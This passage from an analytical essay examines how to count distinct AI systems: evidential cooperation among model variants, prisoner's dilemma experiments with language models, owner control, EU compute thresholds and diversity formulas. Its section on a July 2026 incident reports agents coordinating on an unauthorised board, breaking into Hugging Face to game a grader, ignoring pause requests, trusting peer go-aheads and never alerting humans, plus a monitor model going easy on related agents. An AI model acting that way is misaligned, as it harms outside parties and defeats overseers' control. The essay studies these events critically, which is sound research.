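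For example, both players might submit "cooperate if the difference is at most 0.1, and otherwise defect". If the measured difference is zero, each gets 3. A player who submits "always defect" instead increases the difference, and if the measurement detects this, the other policy defects too, so the player's choice causes the other's action to change. If the measurement detects the switch with probability *d*, the player who switches gets an average of 1*d* + 5(1 − *d*) = 5 − 4*d*. That is less than 3 whenever *d* is above one half, so, ignoring false alarms, even a fairly unreliable measurement can make switching the worse choice.

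Oesterheld and colleagues also proved, under certain assumptions about the measurement, that if either player in an equilibrium ends up using its strategy for dissimilar opponents, the outcome is one that ordinary game theory would allow without any measurement. In the prisoner's dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection, so cooperation in equilibrium requires both players to use their strategies for similar opponents.

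The scheme relies on a trustworthy measure of similarity. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tried to build one for language models. They also proposed a simpler theory, in which an agent considering a change of strategy assumes that each similar agent will make the same change with probability *b*. At *b* = 0 this is ordinary game theory, and at *b* = 1 the agents behave as exact copies and choose whatever common strategy is best for all of them.

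Between those extremes, Kundu and colleagues proved a limit on how much an agent in a group of *n* can lose compared with the best common strategy:

largest possible loss = (best payoff − worst payoff) × (1 − *b*^(*n*−1))

With *b* = 0.95, the limit is 5% of the payoff range for two agents and 62% for twenty, because all the others have to make the same change. A similarity that nearly guarantees cooperation between two variants may guarantee very little among thousands. But this limit is a worst case. In the versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game studied, full cooperation is the only equilibrium once *b* exceeds one half.

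### Copies that want different things

The agents in these games can cooperate without sharing a goal. Each cares only about its own payoff, and thinking alike helps them only because there is an outcome that both prefer to mutual defection. Suppose two instances of one model negotiate the price of a house, one for the buyer and the other for the seller. Thinking alike might help them avoid a breakdown that would hurt both clients. But every extra pound for the seller costs the buyer a pound, and neither instance can work out what the price should be from knowing that the other reasons the same way.

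The two instances face different choices, since one asks for a price and the other offers one. The calculation with *p* applies only to choices that can match. Kundu and colleagues limit their theory to symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs, and point out that exact copies would need the same base model, quantization, surrounding software and prompt. Agents that work for different people will at least have different prompts.

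Owners can also make their variants less alike on purpose. If most variants of a base model cooperate with their relatives, an owner who trains one to defect gets 5 each time it meets a cooperator. The other variants would have to notice the change and respond, which is the problem Oesterheld and colleagues' measurement is supposed to solve. If they can't detect the change, defectors can exploit any habit of cooperating with relatives, and other owners would have good reason to train that habit out of their variants.

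It also matters whom the cooperation serves. Two house-buying agents that avoid a wasteful bidding war are doing what their clients want. Two shops' pricing agents that keep prices high serve their owners at the expense of customers, and Kundu and colleagues warn about this kind of collusion. Hubinger worried that AIs would cooperate against their own principals. That would require a shared aim that their principals lack, and success in the prisoner's dilemma isn't evidence of one.

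### Language models in the prisoner's dilemma

Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and recorded ten decisions at each level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

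Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100%, and tended to reason as a causal decision theorist would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often (70% of the time) at a score of 80%, and less often at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. So whether a model cooperates with a near-copy depends heavily on how it was trained to reason, and a population of variants could inherit a tendency to cooperate or to defect.

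Models that cooperated mostly gave selfish reasons. A judge model found that nearly all the reasoning mentioned the player's own payoff, while concern for the total payoff was rare. Arguments that similar players will choose alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would match them. Most of those assumed that a player that didn't match would defect whatever they chose, and a few assumed that it would do the opposite of what they did. In the game above, an agent that expects the opposite does better by cooperating only if *p* > 5/7, while one that expects defection needs only *p* > 1/3.

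The models were also easily misled. When Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 generally treated it as noise. Even then, at a score of 100%, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but wasn't available. Cooperation fell when the wording stressed differences instead of similarities, and it was much harder to achieve in a game with more than two players.

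Kundu and colleagues then had five models from four developers play each other using real similarity scores. They calculated some of the scores from how often two models gave the same answers to a set of questions. For others, they showed one model the other's answers and reasoning and asked it to judge how similar the two were. The table gives the average payoff, where 1 corresponds to mutual defection and 2 to mutual cooperation.

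| Questions used to measure similarity | Score calculated from answers | Score judged by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles about decision theory | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Very hard exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models' answers to the exam questions differed so much that the similarity scores calculated from them led to almost universal defection. After reading each other's reasoning, the same models judged themselves highly similar and cooperated much more. Models from rival developers can evidently take each other for near-copies, so cooperation based on perceived similarity wouldn't be limited to one model family. It might not require real similarity either, since an outsider could falsely claim to be similar.

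These experiments varied what a model was told about its opponent. None compared variants of one base model with unrelated models. The nearest evidence comes from Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), who told agents whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. As Kundu and colleagues summarize the study, cooperation depended on whether an agent expected the other to reason the same way, not on whether the two were the same model. If that holds more widely, a common base matters only to the extent that it leads variants to reason alike and to expect this of each other.

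Models' willingness to reason this way may be growing. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models had more favourable attitudes towards evidential decision theory. But expressing an attitude in a test does not show that models would carry out a plan with other agents. A single choice between "cooperate" and "defect" also leaves out most of what makes coordination difficult, such as dividing up work and settling disputes.

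### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

A much larger case of coordination happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. It was running tens of thousands of agents at once, each an instance of a model that works through a task with software tools. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but many found a way to leave messages for each other, and some went on to break into Hugging Face's systems.

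Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

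Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Most of the agents were therefore instances of a single model rather than different variants. OpenAI's technical report describes the research model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained, among other things, to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

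The agents also had the same problem. Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents wanted to trick the automatic grader into passing them, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited access to the grader or information about it as a reason for joining. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. An AI system classified the agents' reasons, and METR didn't check the results closely, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

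About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack. Judging by METR's counts, most of them probably never had much chance to join. When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of those quickly took part, so at most about 50 of the 500 came from that group. The rest had presumably stopped running before the attack started or found the board too late.

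A few agents refused. One concluded that the activity was malicious and kept away from it, and OpenAI quotes others that called it unethical and left. Some objected to particular steps. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. But these objections rarely stopped agents from taking part in the attack. One agent acknowledged that it was out of scope but continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

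The agents' failure to alert people is at least as important. Hundreds of instances saw an attack in progress, and none reported it to a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered doing so. People who hope that many AI systems will keep watch on each other are counting on some of them to report what the others do.

### How far the agents acted as one

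In some ways the agents resembled a single organisation. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Many shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR saw no sign of free-riding. Some even ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing so the group could learn something. Most of these agents had little to lose, because they had nearly run out of time or believed the grader would fail them anyway, but at least one still had a large budget left.

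METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense to anyone else. METR suggests that the agents shared unspoken context because they were instances of the same or similar models with the same or similar tasks. This is the best evidence in the incident that shared weights make coordination easier, although the shared tasks could explain much of the agents' understanding. When agents on the board called each other "exact duplicates", they meant that they had the same task.

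In other ways the agents acted more like separate individuals. They overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause and impersonated one another by mistake. One gave the others about forty seconds to object to a risky plan, then went ahead. Whether or not they were parts of a single actor, they coordinated poorly, but well enough to break into a major company.

METR's account may exaggerate the coordination. The transcripts were so long that its investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description. When the investigators requested a second review, another instance wrote that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the code.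 Sol appears to have been lenient toward related models, but without a comparison with an unrelated model, this could equally be a general weakness in how it reads transcripts.

### From instances to variants

The incident is good evidence that instances of one model can coordinate on a large scale when they face the same problem and can communicate. It is much weaker evidence that variants tuned by different owners would do the same, because nobody had given these agents opposing interests, and an agent lost nothing by helping another to pass. Variants that bid against each other for a contract, or guard one company's secrets from another, would have a reason to withhold help.

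The readiness to collaborate may also have come from later training rather than the base model. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began when its models generalised from exercises in which they were supposed to work together, and it found that such communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. A variant built from an earlier checkpoint might lack this tendency, but one built from the finished model would probably inherit it, and light fine-tuning on an unrelated task might not remove it. OpenAI seems to have taken this possibility seriously, since on July 25 it stopped training and running both the research model and models derived from it.

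Even with the same weights, behaviour depended strongly on the setting. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Owners of variants write their own instructions and choose their own software, so two variants with almost the same weights could respond very differently to an invitation to join an attack.

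Agents didn't need identical weights to act together, however. GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined the board and took part in the attack. On July 19, agents running another internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an OpenAI system. OpenAI describes this model as a distinct model from the same family as Astra, its next model, but with different post-training. All three models came from one developer and probably shared much of their training, so we can't tell from these events how a variant from another company would have behaved.

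The agents also took instructions from others without finding out much about them. One had stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. A variant that inherits such trust could end up working for a misaligned variant of the same base model, even if it had shared none of that variant's goals beforehand. It could just as easily work for an unrelated model, or for a person who had learned to post on the board. OpenAI now says it is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. If a developer does this before releasing a base model, every variant starts with some of that protection, whereas an owner who adds it later protects only their own variant.

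## Do different owners make variants into separate actors?

OpenAI ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and it could stop them all. If a thousand companies had each run their own variant of the same model, each would have given its own instructions and been able to shut its own variant down. Variants can therefore be very similar models and still belong to separate actors, provided each owner decides what its variant does. How much an owner decides depends mostly on who holds the weights.

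### What an owner controls

An owner chooses the fine-tuning data and writes the instructions the model receives before each conversation. The owner also decides who can use the model and which tools it can use, such as a web browser or a payment system. The owner can read records of what the model did, replace it with a newer version, or switch it off. An owner has fewer of these powers if the base model's developer keeps the weights and only rents out access.

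| Power | Fine-tune on the developer's servers | Variant on the owner's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data, instructions and tools | The owner, within the developer's rules | The owner |
| Access | The owner admits customers, but the developer can shut everyone out | The owner |
| Monitoring | Both can keep records | The owner |
| Updates | The developer decides how long the model stays available | The owner |
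| Shutdown | Either | The owner |

These powers are enough to set identical models against each other. Suppose two drug companies that use the same model are fighting over a patent. One tells its copy to find grounds for cancelling the patent, and the other tells its copy to defend it. Each copy is given documents that the other will never see, and any gain for one company is a loss for the other. The companies are clearly separate actors in this dispute. But if the model tends to overlook old papers in Japanese, both sides may miss the same paper, and so may the patent office if it uses that model too.

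One company can also run several different models. SpaceX owns Grok Build, a programming tool known as Cursor until late 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, the tool offers OpenAI's models, with a variety of others promised. SpaceX decides which models are available, and its customers choose among them and tell them what to do. SpaceX could remove any of the models with a single decision, even though counting them would make Grok Build look diverse.

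### Renting a model

A company that fine-tunes a closed model usually doesn't receive the weights, so its variant lasts only as long as the developer keeps running the base. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-5, o3 and four related models on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice. Fine-tuned versions stop on the same day as their base, so a hospital and an unrelated games studio that fine-tuned the same model would lose their variants together.

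Moving to the replacement can change the price considerably. GPT-5 mini costs $0.25 per million tokens of input and $2 per million tokens of output, and OpenAI recommends replacing it with GPT-6.1 Terra, at $1 and $5. Consider a business that processes 10 billion tokens of input and 1 billion tokens of output a month:

- GPT-5 mini: $2,500 + $2,000 = $4,500
- GPT-6.1 Terra: $10,000 + $5,000 = $15,000
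- GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper alternative: $1,000 + $500 = $1,500

The bill falls by two-thirds if the cheaper model is good enough and more than triples if it isn't. These figures use standard prices for unmodified models. The owner of a fine-tuned model would also have to train and test a new variant, and the developer may not allow fine-tuning of the replacement.

When Google retires some models, it redirects requests to newer ones. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro after December 1, 2026 go to the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. The customer's software keeps running, but its answers and costs change. This complicates the idea that many customers mean many systems, because a developer can change the behaviour of all its customers' products on one day without any customer making a decision. Companies that host another developer's models can have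 this power too. Amazon and Google, for example, set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host for Anthropic.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Retiring a model affects all its customers, but a developer can also withdraw its models from a single customer. In August 2026, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, an OpenAI customer. SpaceX had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes Grok, so Cursor now belonged to one of OpenAI's competitors.

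Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on November 12 and would provide no new models before then. Its contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It claimed that Twitter had broken a contract after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

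OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended Cursor's access when the deadline came, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most capable model. The agreement also strengthens the protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs, which a competitor could use for distillation.

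The threat was limited because, as Constantin notes, programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own accounts at standard prices. Cursor was also reselling unmodified models. A company with a fine-tune on OpenAI's servers would be in a weaker position, because no other supplier could provide the same variant. Even so, Cursor's access to the next generation of models came to depend on whether OpenAI trusted Cursor's new owner.

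The power to cut off a customer can also make people safer. OpenAI said it has a new level of accountability for how people use Astra. If it found that a customer was using a hosted variant to attack hospitals, it could stop the variant at once, which it couldn't do if the customer had downloaded the weights.

### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor had already been trying to rely less on its suppliers. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Cursor bought models from OpenAI and Anthropic while competing with their programming tools. Cursor reportedly estimated that a customer on Anthropic's $200-a-month plan could use about $5,000 worth of computing. A company that pays Anthropic's normal prices can't offer that much usage at the same price for long.

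In March 2026, Cursor released its own model, Composer 2, at a tenth of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor didn't mention in the announcement that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Accounts differ on who discovered this. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* credits an outside developer who intercepted the program's network traffic and found the base model's name in it, while The Decoder credits Moonshot employees who examined the model. Nobody seems to have needed a lineage test to identify the base. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base next time.

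Cursor had changed Kimi K2.5 a great deal. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), it compared several open models, including GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on how much they knew about programming, how well they kept track of successive edits to a file, and how efficiently they would run. It then trained Kimi K2.5 on a lot of data, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, updating all the weights. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 44.2 for its predecessor. During reinforcement learning, the model's average score and its best score over several attempts both improved. Cursor takes this as a sign that the training did more than make the model reliable at problems it could already solve.

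It is harder to say how much of Composer 2 is Cursor's work. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports a Cursor executive's claim that only about a quarter of the compute behind the model came from the base. The Decoder reports the claim as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different quantity because Cursor also did a lot of reinforcement learning. Either way, the share of compute probably understates how much Composer 2 depends on Moonshot's work. If Cursor had used only its own three-quarters of the compute to train a network with random weights, it wouldn't have had a comparable model, because it would first have had to teach the network language and general knowledge.

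Cursor controlled the resulting model because it chose the training, the price and the product, and Moonshot had no technical means of taking back weights it had already published. Moonshot doesn't seem to have wanted to. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership. Moonshot also said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks, a company that hosts models and runs reinforcement learning for customers. So Cursor still depended on a supplier, but computing power is easier to buy elsewhere than access to a particular closed model.

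The next version, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi checkpoint, and this time Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* named the checkpoint. Cursor also announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, using ten times as much total compute. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI and Cursor trained Grok 4.5 together and that it was released in July.

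Downloading a base model gave Cursor a cheap product that no supplier could switch off, but not the means to make a better base. Rather than wait for Moonshot or someone else to publish one, Cursor joined a company with enough computers to train one. If the new model succeeds, it will add another independently trained base, but Cursor is no longer an independent company.

### National and regional models

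Governments and language communities face the same choice when they want their own model. The European Open Source AI Index lists the base of each model it covers, and Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) reproduce the list in a guide to types of AI model, updated in August 2026. The table shows four models made for particular languages.

| Model | Language | Maker | Base | Developer of the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
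| GEITje | Dutch | Bram Vanroy | Mistral-7B | Mistral, France |
| LeoLM | German | LAION | Llama-2-70B | Meta, United States |
| Llama-Sherkala | Kazakh | G42, United Arab Emirates | Llama-3.1-8B | Meta, United States |
| Claire | French | OpenLLM-France | Falcon-7B | Technology Innovation Institute, United Arab Emirates |

The base models of all four are publicly known, and the main change to each was further training on text in the target language. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter them without asking the base model's developer. A licence may restrict what they do, but the developer can't disable the copy and would have to enforce the licence in court.

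The makers do rely on others for improvements. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and a team that wants a better German model today has to find a newer base and repeat the German training. Other regional projects have trained their own base models. The index lists no outside parent for Switzerland's Apertus or EuroLLM, and it lists OpenLLM-France's second model, Lucie, as built on the group's own base. These projects can plan their next generation without waiting for a foreign company, though they still need the money and computers to train it.

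The index doesn't always trace a model back to its original base. It lists the base of Poro, a model from a Finnish-led group, as Llama-Poro-2-70B-Base, whose name suggests an earlier Llama model. Skywork-OR1 is based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made from one of Alibaba's models, so at least three companies contributed to it. The index lists the base of Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, as "Undisclosed". Many other models, including Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT OSS, have their base listed as "unspecified", so that label alone is no reason to suspect a hidden base.

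A country that fine-tunes a foreign base model can keep its citizens' data at home and be sure that no foreign company will turn the model off, but it can be much less sure of the model's judgement. Itzhak and colleagues found that models with the same base shared more cognitive biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, so Llama-Sherkala and LeoLM may have inherited attitudes that their makers didn't choose. Local ownership of the weights isn't enough if the country wants independence from foreign influence as well as from foreign suppliers.

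### Where the law draws the line

European law has to decide when a modified model counts as somebody's own, because the EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation. The European Commission's guidelines, as first published in July 2025, use compute as an indicative test. A company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. With *b* for the original compute and *m* for the modification:

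*m* > *b* ÷ 3

This is the same as requiring that the modification make up more than a quarter of the total. If a base took 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, the threshold is 10²⁴. A fine-tune that takes 10²¹ operations uses a thousandth of that, so its maker doesn't become a provider. A company that exceeds the threshold has duties only for its modification, and the original developer remains responsible for the base.

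If a quarter of Composer 2's total compute came from Kimi K2.5, Cursor used three times as much compute as went into Kimi K2.5, which is nine times the threshold. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports Cursor's claim that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute budget went into Cursor's additional training. That is about 5.7 times the original compute (85 ÷ 15). Both figures come from Cursor, but even if they were far off, Cursor would still be above the threshold.

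The original developer may not publish how much compute it used. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the figure, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations (about 3.3 × 10²²) for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for one that the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

The test is a practical way to assign paperwork, since compute is fairly easy to calculate, but it is a poor guide to whether two models behave differently. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o hostile by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples, and merging can produce a new model without any training. Neither would use close to a third of the original compute. The result also depends on how much compute the base model took to train. A company that added 10²³ operations of training would become the provider if the original took 2 × 10²³, but not if it took 10²⁵,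 even if the two variants changed equally.

Competition law also deals with dependence, but its concern is what a supplier can do to its customers. In 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned that companies controlling critical inputs for foundation models (its term for large base models and their post-trained versions) might restrict access to protect themselves from competition. It also warned that partnerships between the biggest companies could strengthen their existing market power. Before the takeover, Cursor had reason to worry about both, because its suppliers sold directly to the same programmers. But the dispute of August 2026 doesn't show that OpenAI was trying to weaken a competitor. OpenAI gave a different reason, and it ended up supplying that competitor with its best models.

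Open base models weaken this kind of pressure. Cursor could choose among at least three strong ones, and after downloading one it no longer needed the developer's permission to keep using it. That protection lasts only while somebody keeps publishing open base models that can compete with the closed ones.

### What separate ownership secures

Separate owners bring separate interests to a population of variants, which would be missing if one company ran them all. To get help from other variants, a misaligned variant would have to get past their owners' access controls. Those controls make this harder but don't rule it out, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July.

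Owners of downloaded variants also make separate decisions about shutting them down. Suppose somebody discovers a dangerous fault in a base model with 1,000 variants, and each company able to switch off a variant has a 95% chance of doing so in time. If one developer hosts all the variants, there is a 95% chance that all of them stop and a 5% chance that none do. If 1,000 owners decide independently, about 50 variants will probably keep running, and at least one almost certainly will. Separate ownership is therefore better when the danger comes from losing or misusing control of the whole population at once, and worse when a few surviving copies could do serious harm. A single host may also notice the fault sooner, because it can compare records from many customers who would never share them with each other.

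Different owners make variants into separate actors only if the variants do what their owners want. OpenAI never told its agents to attack anybody, and variants with a thousand different owners and sets of instructions could all inherit the same fault from one base model.

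## How should distinct AI systems be counted?

Ten models from ten unrelated developers, all run by one company, will probably make more varied mistakes than ten variants of one base model, each run by a different company. But the single company can shut down all ten of its models with one decision, while shutting down the variants takes ten decisions if each company holds its variant's weights. Any single measure of diversity will therefore mislead some people, whether it ranks one group above the other or rates them equal.

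How AI systems should be counted depends on what the count is for. A doctor who asks a model for a second opinion on a scan needs one that makes different mistakes from the model she already uses. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a group of models from several families, with an average accuracy of 72%, answers a question correctly. A group of the strongest models, with an average accuracy of 81%, gets it wrong because almost all the GPT models in it make the same mistake. This is only one question. The paper also proves that picking the most accurate models is best when their errors are independent, so accuracy is an insufficient guide only when errors overlap.

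A bank's security team has a different problem, because an attacker chooses what to send its models. Two models that rarely miss the same ordinary questions may still both obey the same malicious prompt. The team needs to know how many separate attacks it would take to break the bank's models. Systemic adversarial robustness measures this.

Someone forecasting the balance of power needs to know who controls each AI system and what its goals are. Rival owners are still separate powers when they use copies of one model. But if the copies shared a goal that none of the owners wanted, and could act on it, the forecaster might have to count the copies together as one more power.

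### Models with equal correlations

For errors, there is a standard way to calculate an effective number, meaning the number of fully independent systems that would give the same diversity. Suppose that *n* models estimate a quantity, that their errors all have variance σ², and that the errors of every pair have correlation *r*. The error of their average estimate then has variance:

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

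The average of *k* independent models would have variance σ² ÷ *k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The statistician Leslie Kish published this formula in 1965 for surveys, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. For 1,000 variants, it gives:

- *r* = 0.1: 1,000 ÷ 100.9 ≈ 9.9
- *r* = 0.5: 1,000 ÷ 500.5 ≈ 2.0

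The effective number of models can't exceed 1/*r*, however many there are. When *r* is 0.5, ten variants count as 1.8 models, and adding another 990 raises that by less than 0.2.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli marked a judgement as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges counted as 2.18 effective votes, while five of them would have counted as 1.96 on average.

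Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models for rough estimates of quantities, like the number of piano tuners in Chicago, and collected 2.5 million answers. Thirty answers from one model were worth little more than one, and thirty answers from different models were worth less than two independent answers. The table adds results from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models as judges, and *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), in which five models classified software.

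| Source | What it counted | Correlation of errors or answers | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 open models | about 0.21 (calculated from the effective number) | 3.5 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | 5 models | about 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
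| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |

These numbers are strikingly low for models that mostly aren't variants of each other. A baseline that allowed for the difficulty of the questions would give higher numbers. Kohli tried this, measuring difficulty by how much people disagreed, and found that difficulty explained little of the panel's shortfall. But a question that people find easy may still be hard for language models.

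The formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated. Kohli checked the result with a method that doesn't need this assumption and got 2.16, which is almost the same. In other populations, the formula could give the same count to very different sets of models. Suppose that 1,000 models consist of ten unrelated families, each with 100 identical copies. The average correlation is about 0.1, so they count as about 10, the same as 1,000 models in which every pair has a correlation of 0.1. But adding an eleventh unrelated family of 100 copies would raise the count to 11, while adding 100 similar models to the evenly correlated population would barely change its count.

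A more serious limitation is that the formula describes the error of an average, not the chance that every model fails at once. If 1,000 models are each wrong 1% of the time, give the same answer on a random tenth of questions, and err independently on the rest, their errors have a correlation of 0.1 and their effective number is about ten. Yet all 1,000 are wrong on one question in a thousand, while ten independent models would all be wrong on about one in 10²⁰. An effective number of ten therefore greatly understates the risk of a disaster that happens only if every system fails.

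Random noise also raises the effective number. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that a model that gets worse in unpredictable ways looks less correlated with the others, although it does not provide a useful second opinion. They therefore credit a change with reducing shared error only if it also makes the group more accurate.

### Families of different sizes

Real populations of models usually have a few big families, so a single correlation describes them badly. Ecologists face a similar difficulty, because a field with ten kinds of grass is less varied than one with ten very different plants. Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a measure that takes this into account. It uses each type's share of the population, *p*, and a similarity *Z* for every pair of types, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*,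 explain that one version of the measure, called order 2, is the inverse of the average similarity between two random draws:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of *p*ᵢ*Z*ᵢⱼ*p*ⱼ over all *i* and *j*)

Take three families of ten variants, all equally common, with a similarity of 0.9 within a family and 0.3 between families. Two random draws produce:

- the same model twice in 1/30 of cases, with similarity 1
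- two variants of one family in 9/30 of cases, with similarity 0.9
- models from different families in 20/30 of cases, with similarity 0.3

The average similarity is 0.033 + 0.27 + 0.2 = 0.503, so the 30 models count as 1 ÷ 0.503, or about 2. Having 100 variants in each family instead of ten raises the count only from 1.99 to 2.00. Adding a fourth family of ten to the original 30 models raises it to 2.2. If every pair of different models had the same similarity *r* and all models were equally common, the measure would reduce to Kish's formula.

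The result depends heavily on the similarities, and also on how much people use each model. The last column of the table shows the result if one family gets 80% of use, the other two get 10% each, and each family's use is spread evenly over its variants.

| Similarity within / between families | All models used equally | One family gets 80% of use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 (every variant is fully distinct) | 30 | 15.2 |
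| 1 / 0 (only the family matters) | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 / 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 / 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The choice of weights also changes the count in real data. Suppose each brand of open language model is fully distinct and all models within a brand are identical. Lambert and Brand's shares of new variants for Qwen, Llama and Gemma then give a count of 1 ÷ (0.69² + 0.11² + 0.10²), or about 2.0. The remaining 10% hardly affects this. OpenRouter's traffic shares (31.1% for DeepSeek and 27.2% for Xiaomi) give a count between 3.8 and 5.9 if no other developer had a larger share than Xiaomi. Open models therefore look two to three times as diverse when weighted by that traffic as when weighted by new variants.

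An analyst can also choose how much weight to give rare types by setting the order of the diversity measure. At order 0, rare types matter as much as common ones, and at order infinity only the most common types matter. If similarity is 0.9 within a family and 0.3 between families, and one family has 80% of use, the effective number is 1.6 at order 0, 1.4 at order 2 and 1.3 at order infinity. A high order is useful for judging the risk that most systems in use will fail at once, and a low order for finding out whether any real alternative exists.

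The definition of similarity usually matters more. *How to partition diversity* (2014) notes that the same measure can count functional groups, lineages or genetic sequences, depending on the kind of similarity used. Two equally common models with similarity *s* count as 2 ÷ (1 + *s*) models. R1 1776 is a version of R1 that Perplexity retrained to remove censorship. If the two had a similarity of 0.95 in mathematics and 0.05 on Chinese politics, they would count as 1.03 systems in mathematics and 1.90 on Chinese politics.

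Many comparisons between models produce a distance instead of a similarity. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) gives a conversion:

similarity = *e*^(−*u* × distance)

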